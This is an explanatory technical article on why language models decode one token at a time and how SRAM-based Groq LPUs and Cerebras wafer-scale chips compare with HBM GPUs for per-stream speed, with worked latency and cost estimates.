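# SRAM and wafer-scale inference chips and the serial speed of AI agents

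## Why do language models write one token at a time, and what limits their speed?

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task. The model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as a code interpreter, reads the result and writes more. Each agent's work runs through one sequence of tokens, which engineers call a stream. The number of tokens per second in that stream, called per-stream speed or "interactivity", determines how fast the agent reasons.

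Most companies run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, in stacks of memory next to the processor. About a decade ago, two American companies, Groq and Cerebras, instead put the weights into much faster memory on the processor itself. Groq links many small chips, while Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. Both were niche suppliers for years. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and OpenAI signed for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity.

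How quickly a single AI research agent can think, and whether hardware can change that, depends on what a chip has to do to produce one token.

### One token after another

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of them, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model needs token 99 as input to compute token 100, so the work on token 100 cannot start until token 99 exists, no matter how many chips are idle.

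Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel, because all of its tokens exist from the start. In decode, they write the answer one token at a time. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson of Google, 2026) describes prefill as usually limited by arithmetic speed and decode as limited by memory speed. Operators often run the two phases on separate machines, because a long prompt that arrives during decoding would otherwise delay every answer in progress. For an agent that writes long chains of reasoning, most of the waiting happens during decode.

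For each output token, the chips go through the model's layers in order. A large model has somewhere between 60 and 130 of them.

1. The chips read the layer's weights from memory, along with stored results for the earlier tokens in the stream.
2. They multiply the numbers that represent the current token by those weights.
3. If several chips share the layer, each one holds only part of the result, so they exchange and add their parts before the next layer can begin.
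4. After the last layer, software picks a token from the probabilities, and the cycle starts again.

The stored results in step 1 are called the KV cache, after "keys" and "values", two sets of numbers that the model computes for each token. The cache saves the chips from reprocessing the whole text for every new token. But it grows with each token, and in an ordinary model the chips have to read all of it to produce the next one.

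Many current models do not use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Its router picks 8 of 256 experts in a layer. For a single stream, the machine reads only the active parameters for each token, but it still has to hold all 671 billion.

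### The least time a token can take

Reading and waiting together give a lower bound:

time per token ≥ (bytes of active weights ÷ combined memory bandwidth of the chips working at once) + (number of layers × delay per layer)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from memory per second. The delay per layer covers the time spent starting each operation and exchanging results between chips.

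For a model with 32 billion active parameters stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, generating each token requires reading 32 GB. A GPU with 22 TB/s of bandwidth needs about 1.5 milliseconds to do this, which limits a single stream to about 690 tokens per second before counting any delay. Ma and Patterson's table of memory generations implies a lower bandwidth for Nvidia's Rubin GPU, with eight stacks at about 2 TB/s each, which would reduce the limit to about 510. The example also assumes that the GPU has room for the inactive experts, but it doesn't for the largest models.

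The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same division of bandwidth by model size to a phone with 77 GB/s of bandwidth and an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The result is about 19 tokens per second, in line with current flagship phones. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, no single GPU-class device exceeds a few tens of tokens per second.

Using more GPUs cuts the time spent reading weights, but delays limit the gain in speed. Eight 22 TB/s GPUs, each reading an eighth of the weights, finish in 0.18 milliseconds, which would allow 5,500 tokens per second if bandwidth were the only limit. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models serving speed in detail around the H100, Nvidia's GPU of 2022. It puts the start of an operation at about 4 microseconds, and its formula gives about 9 microseconds for an exchange among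 eight GPUs, with four such rounds per layer. With those delays, a 60-layer model spends 3.1 milliseconds per token waiting and generates about 300 tokens per second.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), by Nvidia researchers, makes much more optimistic assumptions of 0.2 microseconds per exchange in a small group of chips, three exchanges per layer and no software overhead. Under these assumptions, the same eight GPUs would reach about 4,600 tokens per second. The paper studies limits and uses latencies that only some specialised chips have demonstrated, so the result is an estimate of what good engineering might reach, not what customers get. It is fifteen times the speed in the previous calculation, although the memory and the model are identical.

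### Where the delay comes from

In an earlier post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil argued against judging an AI's thinking speed by its processor's clock speed. People sometimes conclude that AI systems must think many orders of magnitude faster than humans because a GPU's clock ticks roughly a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain fire at most about a hundred times a second. The post's figures are for the A100, a GPU from 2020, and are now out of date, but the argument still explains a good deal.

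Any useful piece of work takes more than one clock tick. A read from the A100's nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and a read from the next one takes 200 to 350. With the other overheads, the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has 100 layers with two of these multiplications each, and none of the 200 can start before the previous one ends. The time per token is therefore the number of multiplications times the time each one takes. At 100 microseconds each, that is 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

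The figure of 100 microseconds per multiplication is questionable because it rests on the assumption that the operator wants the chip well used. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second if memory could keep up. So the limit of 50 tokens per second applies more to producing tokens cheaply than to producing them quickly. One commenter under the post pointed out that a Cerebras-style chip might have drastically lower latency than a GPU even if it did no more arithmetic per area of silicon.

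More recent measurements show the same overhead. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, one stream at a time. On the L4, which has 0.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, decode ran at about 81% of the maximum speed that bandwidth allows. On the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth, it ran at 27% of the maximum. Each token took 14.8 milliseconds, when reading from memory alone should have taken about 4.

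Chen attributes the gap to the time the host computer spends launching each small operation, which barely affects a slow card but dominates the running time of a fast one. To test this, he recorded the sequence of operations once and replayed it, which removes most of the launching. The H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3%, consistent with his explanation. But the H100 still needed 11.8 milliseconds, so launching accounts for perhaps a third of the gap at most, and the rest is unexplained. The study also used plain research software and small models. Commercial serving systems already replay recorded sequences and should run closer to the ceiling.

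### Why adding GPUs stops helping

Whether chips are "working at once", as the bound requires, depends on how the operator divides the model. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix. All the chips multiply at the same time and then combine their results, so their bandwidth adds up for a single stream. In pipeline parallelism, successive layers sit on successive chips, and a token passes through them in turn. Ten chips in a pipeline hold ten times as many weights as one, but a stream moves at the speed of one chip, because at any moment the other nine are idle or busy with other streams. Pipelines therefore increase capacity and throughput (tokens per second summed over all streams) but don't shorten an individual user's wait.

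Tensor parallelism does shorten it, up to a point. In the simpler version of his model, Erdil approximates the time for an exchange among N GPUs as 2 microseconds × (√N − 1). That is optimistic, at one microsecond per hop between neighbours. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers and 140 GB of weights at 16 bits, running on H100s with 3.3 TB/s each, the formula gives these results:

| GPUs | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
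|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The stream is fastest with a group of 26 GPUs. Beyond that, each added GPU adds more time for exchanges than it saves in reading, so spending more on GPUs does not make the stream faster. A different network layout would reduce the slowdown for very large groups but not eliminate it.

At the best group size, and for large models, the shortest possible time per token comes to roughly

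3 × (layers × exchanges per layer × time per hop)^(2/3) × (weight bytes ÷ bandwidth of one GPU)^(1/3)

With these exponents, doubling every GPU's bandwidth cuts the time per token by about a fifth, while halving the time per hop cuts it by more than a third. Erdil found support for this in speed listings from 2024. Groq's chip had up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with 3.3 TB/s for the H100, but Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia hardware.

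The maximum speed of GPUs therefore depends on how quickly they can exchange results. Erdil's full model, using delays taken from Nvidia's communication software, predicts a maximum of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, on 48 H100s. Davies and colleagues estimate 776 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips with somewhat faster memory, mostly because they assume exchanges take 1.5 microseconds, which is short enough for all 128 chips to be useful. They conclude that extra memory bandwidth is wasted unless exchanges take about a microsecond.

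### Many streams, one reading

Decoding a single stream leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle because the chip does little arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. The number of operations per byte read is called arithmetic intensity. With one stream and 8-bit weights, each byte is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is 2. An H100 can perform about 600 such operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is unused.

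Operators fill the gap by batching. The chip reads a weight once and applies it to the current token of many streams, so with b streams the intensity rises to about 2b. Reading and arithmetic balance at a batch size of

b = (bytes per weight × operations per second) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

which for the H100 is about 300. In the simplest model, 300 streams run exactly as fast as one, and throughput is 300 times higher.

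In practice, streams slow each other down long before the batch reaches 300, partly because they share the weights but each needs its own KV cache. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters and no experts, has a cache of about 360 KB per token of context. Each new token in a stream with 100,000 tokens of context therefore requires reading 36 GB of cache. The weights take up 244 GB, so with more than about seven such streams, the chips spend longer reading caches than reading weights. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to around a sixth of that size, but adding 6 GB of cache to the 32 GB in the earlier example would still lower the ceiling from 690 to about 580 tokens per second. Contexts of this length are ordinary for agents. Xie and colleagues found a median input of about 96,000 tokens across some 432,000 requests from coding agents.

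Mixture of experts makes the slowdown worse. One stream on DeepSeek R1 needs 8 experts in each layer, but different streams need different ones. If the router chose at random, a batch of 32 would use 64% of the experts and a batch of 128 nearly all of them. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) measured a similar 50 to 60% at a batch of 32 in *InferenceX v2*, a benchmark report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. With a batch of 128, the chips read almost all 671 billion parameters at each step, about eighteen times as many as a single stream requires. The amount of data in each exchange between chips also grows in proportion to the batch size.

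The operator therefore has to choose between speed for each user and tokens per dollar. Patel and colleagues put the cost of running DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B200 GPUs at about $0.56 per million output tokens when each stream runs at 50 tokens per second, and at around $4 when each runs at 125. On the same chips, 2.5 times the speed costs roughly seven times as much per token. Patel and colleagues see the same tradeoff in Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs at 2.5 times the standard speed for at least six times the price. So when a service delivers 40 tokens per second, that speed usually reflects a commercial decision as well as a physical limit.

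Operators divide the model across chips differently depending on the batch size. Expert parallelism, which places whole experts on different chips, needs less communication than tensor parallelism, which slices every expert across the chips. But with few streams, expert parallelism leaves some chips with no tokens and others with too many. On eight B200s, Patel and colleagues found that pure tensor parallelism was best for batches of up to 16. For batches of 128 or more, the best set-up used expert parallelism and gave each chip its own streams.

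### Drafting ahead

Speculative decoding is one way around the bound that needs no new hardware. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then computes, in a single pass, the probability it would have given to each. This pass takes only slightly longer than producing one token, because the chip uses the same weights it reads for all the drafted tokens, as in prefill.

Software accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written every token, so quality does not drop.

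The gain depends on how often the draft is right. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, Erdil gives the expected number of tokens per pass as (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α). With α at 0.8, the middle of the range he observed, and five drafted tokens, that is about 3.4 tokens for each reading of the large model's weights. After accounting for drafting time, his model gives a 66% increase in speed for Llama 3 70B at a fixed cost and a doubling for Llama 3.1 405B.

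Some newer models have extra output layers that let them draft the following tokens themselves, a method known as multi-token prediction. It can greatly reduce the price of running a model at high speeds. At 150 tokens per second on Nvidia's GB300, Patel and colleagues put the price of DeepSeek R1 at $2.35 per million tokens without it and $0.11 with it. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less when the batch is small, because each drafted token may use different experts, whose weights must also be read from memory.

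A limit such as the 690 above therefore applies to passes per second. Drafting raises the limit on tokens per second to perhaps two or three times that number, on both GPUs and competing chips.

### SRAM against HBM

The memory beside a GPU is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary memory of computers, wired closely to the processor. SRAM is memory on the processor die itself. Every processor has some SRAM as cache, but Groq and Cerebras use it as the main store for weights. The clearest way to compare the two kinds of memory is by how long a chip takes to read everything it holds.

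| Chip | Main memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | HBM | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 24 ms |
| Groq, first generation | SRAM | 0.23 GB | up to 80 TB/s | 3 µs |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2 µs |

If an H100's memory is full of weights and the GPU must read all of them for every token, it can generate at most about 41 tokens per second. The only way to go faster is to spread the model over more GPUs than are needed to hold it, so that most of each GPU's memory isn't used for each token. An SRAM chip can read all of its weights for every token in only microseconds.

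SRAM's main drawback is its limited capacity. An SRAM cell normally takes six transistors to hold a bit, while a DRAM cell takes one transistor and a capacitor, and SRAM takes up expensive silicon that could otherwise be used for arithmetic. Xie and colleagues call SRAM far more expensive per bit but don't give a figure. They report that Cerebras uses half the area of a wafer for 44 GB of SRAM, while a single HBM stack holds 36 GB and a current high-end GPU carries eight of them. SRAM's density is unlikely to improve much, since its cells have practically stopped shrinking at manufacturing generations beyond 5 nanometres. HBM has also become more expensive, with Ma and Patterson finding that its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025.

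Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient because language models soon outgrew the designs that relied on it, and both companies that built them had to add external DRAM. Davies and colleagues likewise find that DRAM-based machines deliver more tokens per dollar and per watt once synchronisation is fast. Both groups work for companies whose main AI chips use HBM, but their arithmetic on capacity is hard to dispute. They mostly measure the cost of serving many users, though Davies and colleagues also model the speed of a single stream. In that model, advanced stacked DRAM, SRAM chips and wafer-scale chips reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with 128,000 tokens of context, while no system with the older HBM3 memory reaches 1,000 on the large models. Davies and colleagues see no way to reach 10,000 tokens per second through hardware alone, and call for smaller models, shorter contexts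 or algorithms that produce more tokens in parallel.

Arithmetic intensity explains why both sides can be right. The Cerebras wafer has so much memory bandwidth that its arithmetic units and memory balance at 0.74 operations per byte. Decoding a single stream takes about 2 operations per byte, which is enough in theory to keep all of those units busy. Unlike a GPU, the wafer therefore doesn't need a large batch to do so.

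For the model with 32 GB of active weights, a wafer's bandwidth would cut the time needed to read the weights from 1.5 milliseconds to 1.5 microseconds. Nearly all the remaining time is delay. Even one microsecond of delay per layer adds up to 60 microseconds over 60 layers, forty times the reading time. A large model does not fit on one such chip, so every token also has to cross from chip to chip as it passes through the layers.

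## How do Groq's chips work, and what does Nvidia pair them with?

Groq, founded in California in 2016, set out to build a chip on which the timing of every operation is known in advance. The company first called it the Tensor Streaming Processor and later the language processing unit (LPU). Its engineers started with the compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions, and then designed the hardware, according to WikiChip's *Groq Tensor Streaming Processor Delivers 1 PetaOPS of Compute*.

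### The first chip

Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM and no external memory. The weights, the KV cache and all intermediate results have to stay on the chip (Patel and Nishball, 2024, *Groq Inference Tokenomics*), so no useful language model fits on a single one. Erdil puts the chip's memory bandwidth at up to 80 TB/s, about 24 times that of an H100, but its memory capacity is about 1/350 of the H100's.

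Most processors consist of many similar cores, each with its own arithmetic, memory and control circuits. Groq instead put units of the same kind together in strips, or "slices", that run from the top of the chip to the bottom. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe four kinds:

- memory slices, which hold the SRAM
- matrix slices, which multiply by the weights
- vector slices, which do simpler arithmetic on each number in a list
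- switch slices, which rearrange data, for example by transposing it

Instructions travel up and down within a slice, while data flows sideways from one slice to the next. A list of numbers can leave a memory slice, pass through a matrix slice and then enter a vector slice without returning to memory.

### A timetable for every operation

No one can predict exactly when a GPU will have a result ready, because reading a number takes longer if it isn't in the nearest cache, and as the program runs, circuits select which waiting operation goes next. Groq left out the caches and most of these circuits. Groq's *Determinism and the Tensor Streaming Processor* says the chip has no interlocks, which hold back an instruction until its data arrives, and no arbiters, which select between competing requests. Each operation takes a fixed number of clock cycles, so the compiler can work out in advance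 where every number will be at every cycle.

This helps even more when the work spans several chips. In a technical post from August 2026, Nvidia divides the time for a transfer into a fixed delay before the first bit arrives and the time to send the data. On an ordinary network, the fixed delay includes choosing a link, preparing the sender and receiver, and resolving conflicts with other traffic.

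When a machine serves only a few streams, the fixed delay accounts for nearly all the time an exchange between chips takes. In Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, the intermediate result for one token is 8,192 numbers, or about 8 KB at 8 bits each. Groq's current chip can send roughly 1.25 TB/s, so sending them takes only about 7 nanoseconds. Erdil's formula gives about 9 microseconds for an exchange among eight H100s, more than a thousand times as long.

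A timetable removes most of that delay. Suppose chip A finishes a result at cycle 1,000 and the link to chip B takes 200 cycles. The compiler places a "send" instruction on A at cycle 1,000 and a "use" instruction on B at cycle 1,200, and keeps other traffic off the link at that moment, so B doesn't need to check whether the data has arrived. If A and B have no direct link, a third chip forwards the data at a cycle the compiler also fixes.

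For this to work, all the chips have to keep the same time. But their clocks run at slightly different rates, so the timetables would slowly drift apart. *A Software-Defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2022), Groq's paper on linking its chips, introduces a "runtime deskew" instruction to realign them. The current generation uses a hardware protocol that cancels the drift, along with periodic software synchronisation, according to a March 2026 post by Nvidia.

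Once the chips' clocks are synchronized, the compiler can plan work for hundreds of chips as if they were one very large processor. It can divide a single layer among many of them because each exchange of data no longer takes several microseconds. That delay makes extra GPUs useless beyond a certain number.

The compiler can also have a chip start sending a result before it has computed the whole matrix. Groq's chips handle data in 320-byte pieces, and each piece can leave as soon as it is ready. With small batches, this hides part of the remaining transfer time.

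The drawback is that the work has to be known at compile time. Multiplying by a fixed set of weights meets this requirement easily, but attention is harder to handle because the KV caches keep growing.

### Llama 2 70B in 2023

Groq's best-known early demonstration used Llama 2 70B, which Meta released on 18 July 2023. Groq's *Introducing the LPU System* (2023) gives the speed per user at each stage:

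| Date | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|
| 24 July, first version | 10 |
| 29 July | 65 |
| 3 August | 100 |
| 31 August | 240 |
| Later in 2023 | over 300 |

These are the company's own measurements. Groq had only one generation of chip at the time, so the thirtyfold gain must have come from better schedules, and perhaps from using more chips.

Even 300 tokens per second is well below the limit set by memory bandwidth. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 70 GB. If the chips worked strictly one after another, each reading its share at 80 TB/s, reading all the weights would take about 0.9 milliseconds per token, which would limit the speed to about 1,140 tokens per second. At 300 tokens per second, each token took 3.3 milliseconds, so reading the weights accounts for about a quarter of the time. The rest went to arithmetic, transfers and gaps in the schedule.

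The 70 GB of weights would fill 304 chips. Groq's announcement doesn't include the number of chips used in the demonstration, though people often say it was 576. Patel and Nishball report that number for a different model, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, which Groq ran on eight racks of nine servers with eight chips each. Groq could plausibly have used the same system for Llama, but there is little evidence that it did.

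If it did, the 576 chips had about 132 GB of SRAM in total, slightly less than the 140 GB that Llama 2 70B needs at 16 bits. Groq must therefore have stored at least some of the weights in a shorter format. Storing all of them at 8 bits would leave about 62 GB free.

KV caches could use up most of that. Llama 2 70B needs about 0.33 MB of cache per token at 16 bits, so a stream at the model's full context of 4,096 tokens takes 1.3 GB, or the memory of six chips. A pipeline also needs many streams at once to keep its stages busy. If each of the 72 servers were one stage, 72 streams at half the maximum length would take up 48 GB.

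Some of the remaining space holds intermediate results, and some is wasted because layers don't divide evenly among chips. Groq also built its systems from racks of 72 chips, so the weights alone would have required five racks, or 360 chips. Mixtral's 47 billion parameters would fill about 200 Groq chips at 8 bits per parameter or 400 at 16, while a single H100 can hold the model if it serves only a few streams.

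### The Nvidia deal and the Groq 3

Groq's second-generation chip never reached customers. Patel and colleagues write that its links to other chips could not run at the planned 112 gigabits per second, which is a serious fault in a design that depends on those links.

On Christmas Eve 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion for Groq's technology and staff. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) describes it as a licensing and talent deal. Patel and colleagues say that Nvidia hired most of the team and that regulators would probably have blocked an outright acquisition. Groq remains a separate company and runs a cloud service on its own chips.

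The first product of the deal is the Groq 3 LPU, also called the LP30. It is the third generation of Groq's design, and Patel and colleagues say Nvidia had no part in designing it. Nvidia sells it as a companion to Rubin, its current GPU.

| | First Groq chip | Groq 3 LPU | Nvidia Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 230 MB SRAM | 500 MB SRAM | 288 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 80 TB/s | 150 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
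| Time to read it all once | 3 µs | 3 µs | 13 ms |
| Manufacturer | GlobalFoundries | Samsung | TSMC |

The Groq 3 doesn't use HBM or TSMC's most advanced production lines, which are both scarce. Nvidia can therefore make these chips without making fewer GPUs.

Nvidia sells the Groq 3 in racks of 256 chips, under the name LPX. A rack has 128 GB of SRAM, less than half the memory of a single Rubin GPU, but its combined bandwidth is about 40,000 TB/s, roughly 1,800 times the GPU's. Nvidia also lists 12 TB per rack of ordinary DRAM, which is much slower.

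The rack that Nvidia showed in March had 32 trays of eight chips. Patel and colleagues expected the production version to have 16 trays of 16 chips. They say each chip links directly to the 15 others in its tray and to one chip in each of the other 15 trays. Data could then get from any chip to any other in at most two steps.

At 8 bits per weight, a rack can hold at most 128 billion parameters, and fewer when it also stores KV caches. The largest models would need many racks for their weights alone. Patel and colleagues report that a later version, the LP40, will have DRAM stacked directly on the chip to add memory capacity, though this will sacrifice some speed.

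### Splitting each layer between GPUs and LPUs

For large models, Nvidia gives the LPUs only part of each layer. A language model's layer has two main parts. The attention part compares the current token with earlier ones, which requires reading the KV cache. The feed-forward part multiplies the result by large blocks of weights, without using other tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, these blocks are the experts, and they make up most of the parameters.

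The two parts need different hardware. Attention needs a lot of memory for the KV caches. The feed-forward part needs no memory of earlier tokens, and its calculations are the same each time, which suits a fixed schedule. Engineers call this split "attention and feed-forward disaggregation". Patel and colleagues trace it to two earlier serving systems, MegaScale-Infer and Step-3.

It works as follows:

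1. The GPUs read the prompt and build the KV cache, which stays in their HBM.
2. To produce a new token, the GPUs compute attention for the first layer.
3. A router chooses experts for the token, and the GPUs send the intermediate result to the LPUs that hold them.
4. The LPUs multiply it by the experts' weights, which are already in SRAM.
5. The LPUs send their results back, and the GPUs combine them and begin attention for the next layer.
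6. After the last layer, the system picks the token and starts again from step 2.

Each token therefore makes a round trip between the two machines at every layer. Nvidia's August post instead describes one exchange per "full-attention" layer, meaning a layer whose attention covers the whole context. In some models, only some layers have full attention, and the rest look back over a short window. The caches for these short-window layers are small, so presumably they can stay on the LPUs.

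The round trips leave little time for anything else. At 400 tokens per second, a model with 60 full-attention layers has about 42 microseconds per layer for attention, the experts and both crossings. Drafting tokens ahead would allow more time per layer. The data also passes through an extra chip that converts Groq's signals to Ethernet, and then through a network switch. Nvidia says on its product page that the connection reduces latency to "near zero" but doesn't give a figure.

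The stream also still depends on the speed of HBM. A compressed cache like DeepSeek-V3's takes about 70 KB per token at 16 bits, or about 28 GB for a context of 400,000 tokens. A single Rubin GPU would need about 1.3 milliseconds to read it, half of the 2.5 milliseconds available for each token at 400 tokens per second. Eight GPUs could read it in about 0.16 milliseconds but would then have to exchange results.

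To keep the GPUs and LPUs busy, the operator divides the streams into groups. While the LPUs process one group, the GPUs compute attention for another, and then the groups swap. This increases throughput, but each stream still has to wait for the GPUs and the LPUs in turn.

Nvidia offers two other ways to combine the machines. In one, the GPUs process only the prompt and send the KV cache to the LPUs, which generate the whole answer. This avoids the round trips, but the weights and the cache must both fit on the LPUs. In the other, the LPUs run a small model that drafts tokens and the GPUs run the large model that checks them. Only the drafted tokens and the corrections cross between the racks. Patel and colleagues estimate that drafting usually yields 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass of the large model.

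### The claim of 35 times the throughput

Nvidia says LPX racks combined with its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, deliver up to 35 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as its GB200 NVL72. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs from the previous generation, Blackwell. The comparison assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, a context of 400,000 tokens and a speed of about 400 tokens per second per stream.

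The figure is Nvidia's own projection, and the company's product page labels the chart "Projected performance subject to change." It is for throughput at a given speed, so it doesn't mean that a stream runs 35 times faster.

The result depends heavily on the speed chosen. A GPU system's throughput falls towards zero as it approaches its maximum speed per stream, so almost any faster machine has a very large advantage near that point. At 50 tokens per second the ratio would be much smaller, and the LPUs might not help at all.

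The comparison also mixes two improvements, since the new system has both newer GPUs and LPUs. Nvidia projects up to 5 times the GB200 rack's revenue per megawatt from Rubin GPUs alone, and up to 10 times with LPX added. These projections suggest that the LPUs contribute a factor of about two, but the revenue figures depend on customers paying high prices for fast tokens, with $45 and $150 per million in the top two tiers.

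### Production and measurements so far

Nvidia (2026) announced on 24 August that LPX was in full production. Its first cloud customer is Nebius. The racks there should start operating later in the year, according to Avcıoğlu (2026) in *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*. Groq plans to install LPX racks in its own cloud with Dell's help. Amazon's cloud division announced in March that it would use the chips too.

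These are all plans, and the August announcements from Nvidia, Nebius and Groq don't mention a rack already serving customers. Sales of the GPUs are further along. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October. That total covers the whole platform, so it doesn't show how many LPX racks have shipped, if any.

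Nvidia published the first outside measurement on the day it announced full production. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, ran Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters and no experts. With 100,000 tokens of context, the median speed for a single user was 3,431 tokens per second, which some press reports wrongly gave as the output of a whole rack. The test was only partly independent, because Nvidia had set up the machine in its own data centre.

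With 10,000 tokens of context, the median was 3,382 tokens per second, so a context ten times as long did not slow the system down. Nvidia attributes this to the fixed timing and to dividing the work among many chips. Its own test on coding questions, using SPEED-Bench, gave a higher median of 4,767 tokens per second.

At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes about 290 microseconds. A full rack reading all the weights at once, at 8 bits per weight, would need less than one microsecond. Almost all of the time therefore goes to delays other than reading weights, even though the machine's designers set out to remove those delays.

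The Gemma result is weak evidence of how well the split between GPUs and LPUs works. At 8 bits, the model's weights take up about a quarter of a rack's SRAM, leaving enough room for the cache that the LPUs can generate the whole answer themselves. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need the GPUs at every full-attention layer. Nvidia's August post offers only a projection for that case, based on a scaled-up version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* also says the larger test is the cost of deployment, the range of models and how well LPX works with Vera Rubin at production scale.

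## How does a wafer-scale chip work, and where does it fall short?

Groq connects hundreds of small chips with fast, precisely timed links. Cerebras, founded in 2015, avoids most of those links by leaving the chips joined on the silicon wafer. Its processor, the Wafer Scale Engine (WSE), is a square 21.5 cm on a side, with about 57 times the area of an H100.

Engineers tried to build wafer-scale chips long before Cerebras did. Trilogy Systems, for example, tried to build a mainframe computer this way in 1980 (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025, *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems*). Its chip was 2.5 inches on a side. Cerebras released its first wafer in 2019 and the WSE-3 in 2024. The CS-3, the machine built around the WSE-3, contains one wafer.

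### Eighty-four copies of one pattern

A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned plate called a reticle. The light covers at most 858 mm² at a time, so the machine exposes one field, moves along and exposes the next. It leaves narrow blank strips called scribe lines between the fields, where a saw later cuts the wafer into chips.

Cerebras runs wires across the scribe lines instead of cutting the wafer along them. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) describes the WSE-3 as a grid of 84 identical fields, 12 by 7. Each field covers about 550 mm², enough for a large ordinary chip. SRAM and processor cores each take up half of the silicon.

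The chip uses 900,000 tiny cores. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes each one as an arithmetic unit, a router and 48 KB of SRAM. A core is connected only to its four immediate neighbours and exchanges 32-bit messages with them, so data for a distant core has to pass through every router on the way. The cores have no caches and no shared memory.

The WSE-3's 44 GB of SRAM and 21 PB/s (21,000 TB/s) of bandwidth are sums over all the cores. A single core reads its own memory at only about 23 GB/s, slower than a phone's memory. To get the full bandwidth, software has to spread the weights over the whole wafer so that every core multiplies by its own share. The cores then pass their partial results across the mesh and add them up.

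### Working around defects

No factory can make a whole wafer without defects. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) assumes one defect per 1,000 mm² for the 5-nanometre process TSMC uses to make the wafers. At that rate, each WSE-3 has about 46 defects, so Cerebras would almost never get a working chip if a single defect ruined it.

Cerebras makes its cores so small that it can tolerate losing some. Each takes up about 0.05 mm², so 46 defects destroy around 2 mm² of silicon. Nvidia also puts spare cores on the H100, but its cores are about a hundred times larger. Cerebras calculates that the 72 H100-sized chips that fit on a wafer would together have 59 defects and lose 361 mm² of silicon. The company acknowledges that this comparison is simplified. Circuits other than cores may take up as much as half of a chip, and a cluster of defects can still disable the whole chip.

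The wafer has 970,000 cores, 70,000 of which are switched off, far more than 46 defects would require. This is partly because a spare has to be near the core it replaces. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* explains that on the first wafer, a local spare took over from a defective core, and spares in undamaged areas stayed off. But spares made up only 1 to 1.5% of that wafer's cores, compared with 7% now, and it isn't clear why the share grew. Small cores make a wafer-sized chip possible, but they don't save much silicon overall, since Cerebras uses 93% of its cores and Nvidia uses 132 of the H100's 144, or 92%.

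Messages also have to get around the dead cores. The mesh has redundant links, and Cerebras can reconfigure the routes. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras also orders custom masks for the upper layers of wiring in each batch of wafers, to route around that batch's defective cores. The masks add considerably to the cost, but nearly every wafer ends up usable.

### Power and heat

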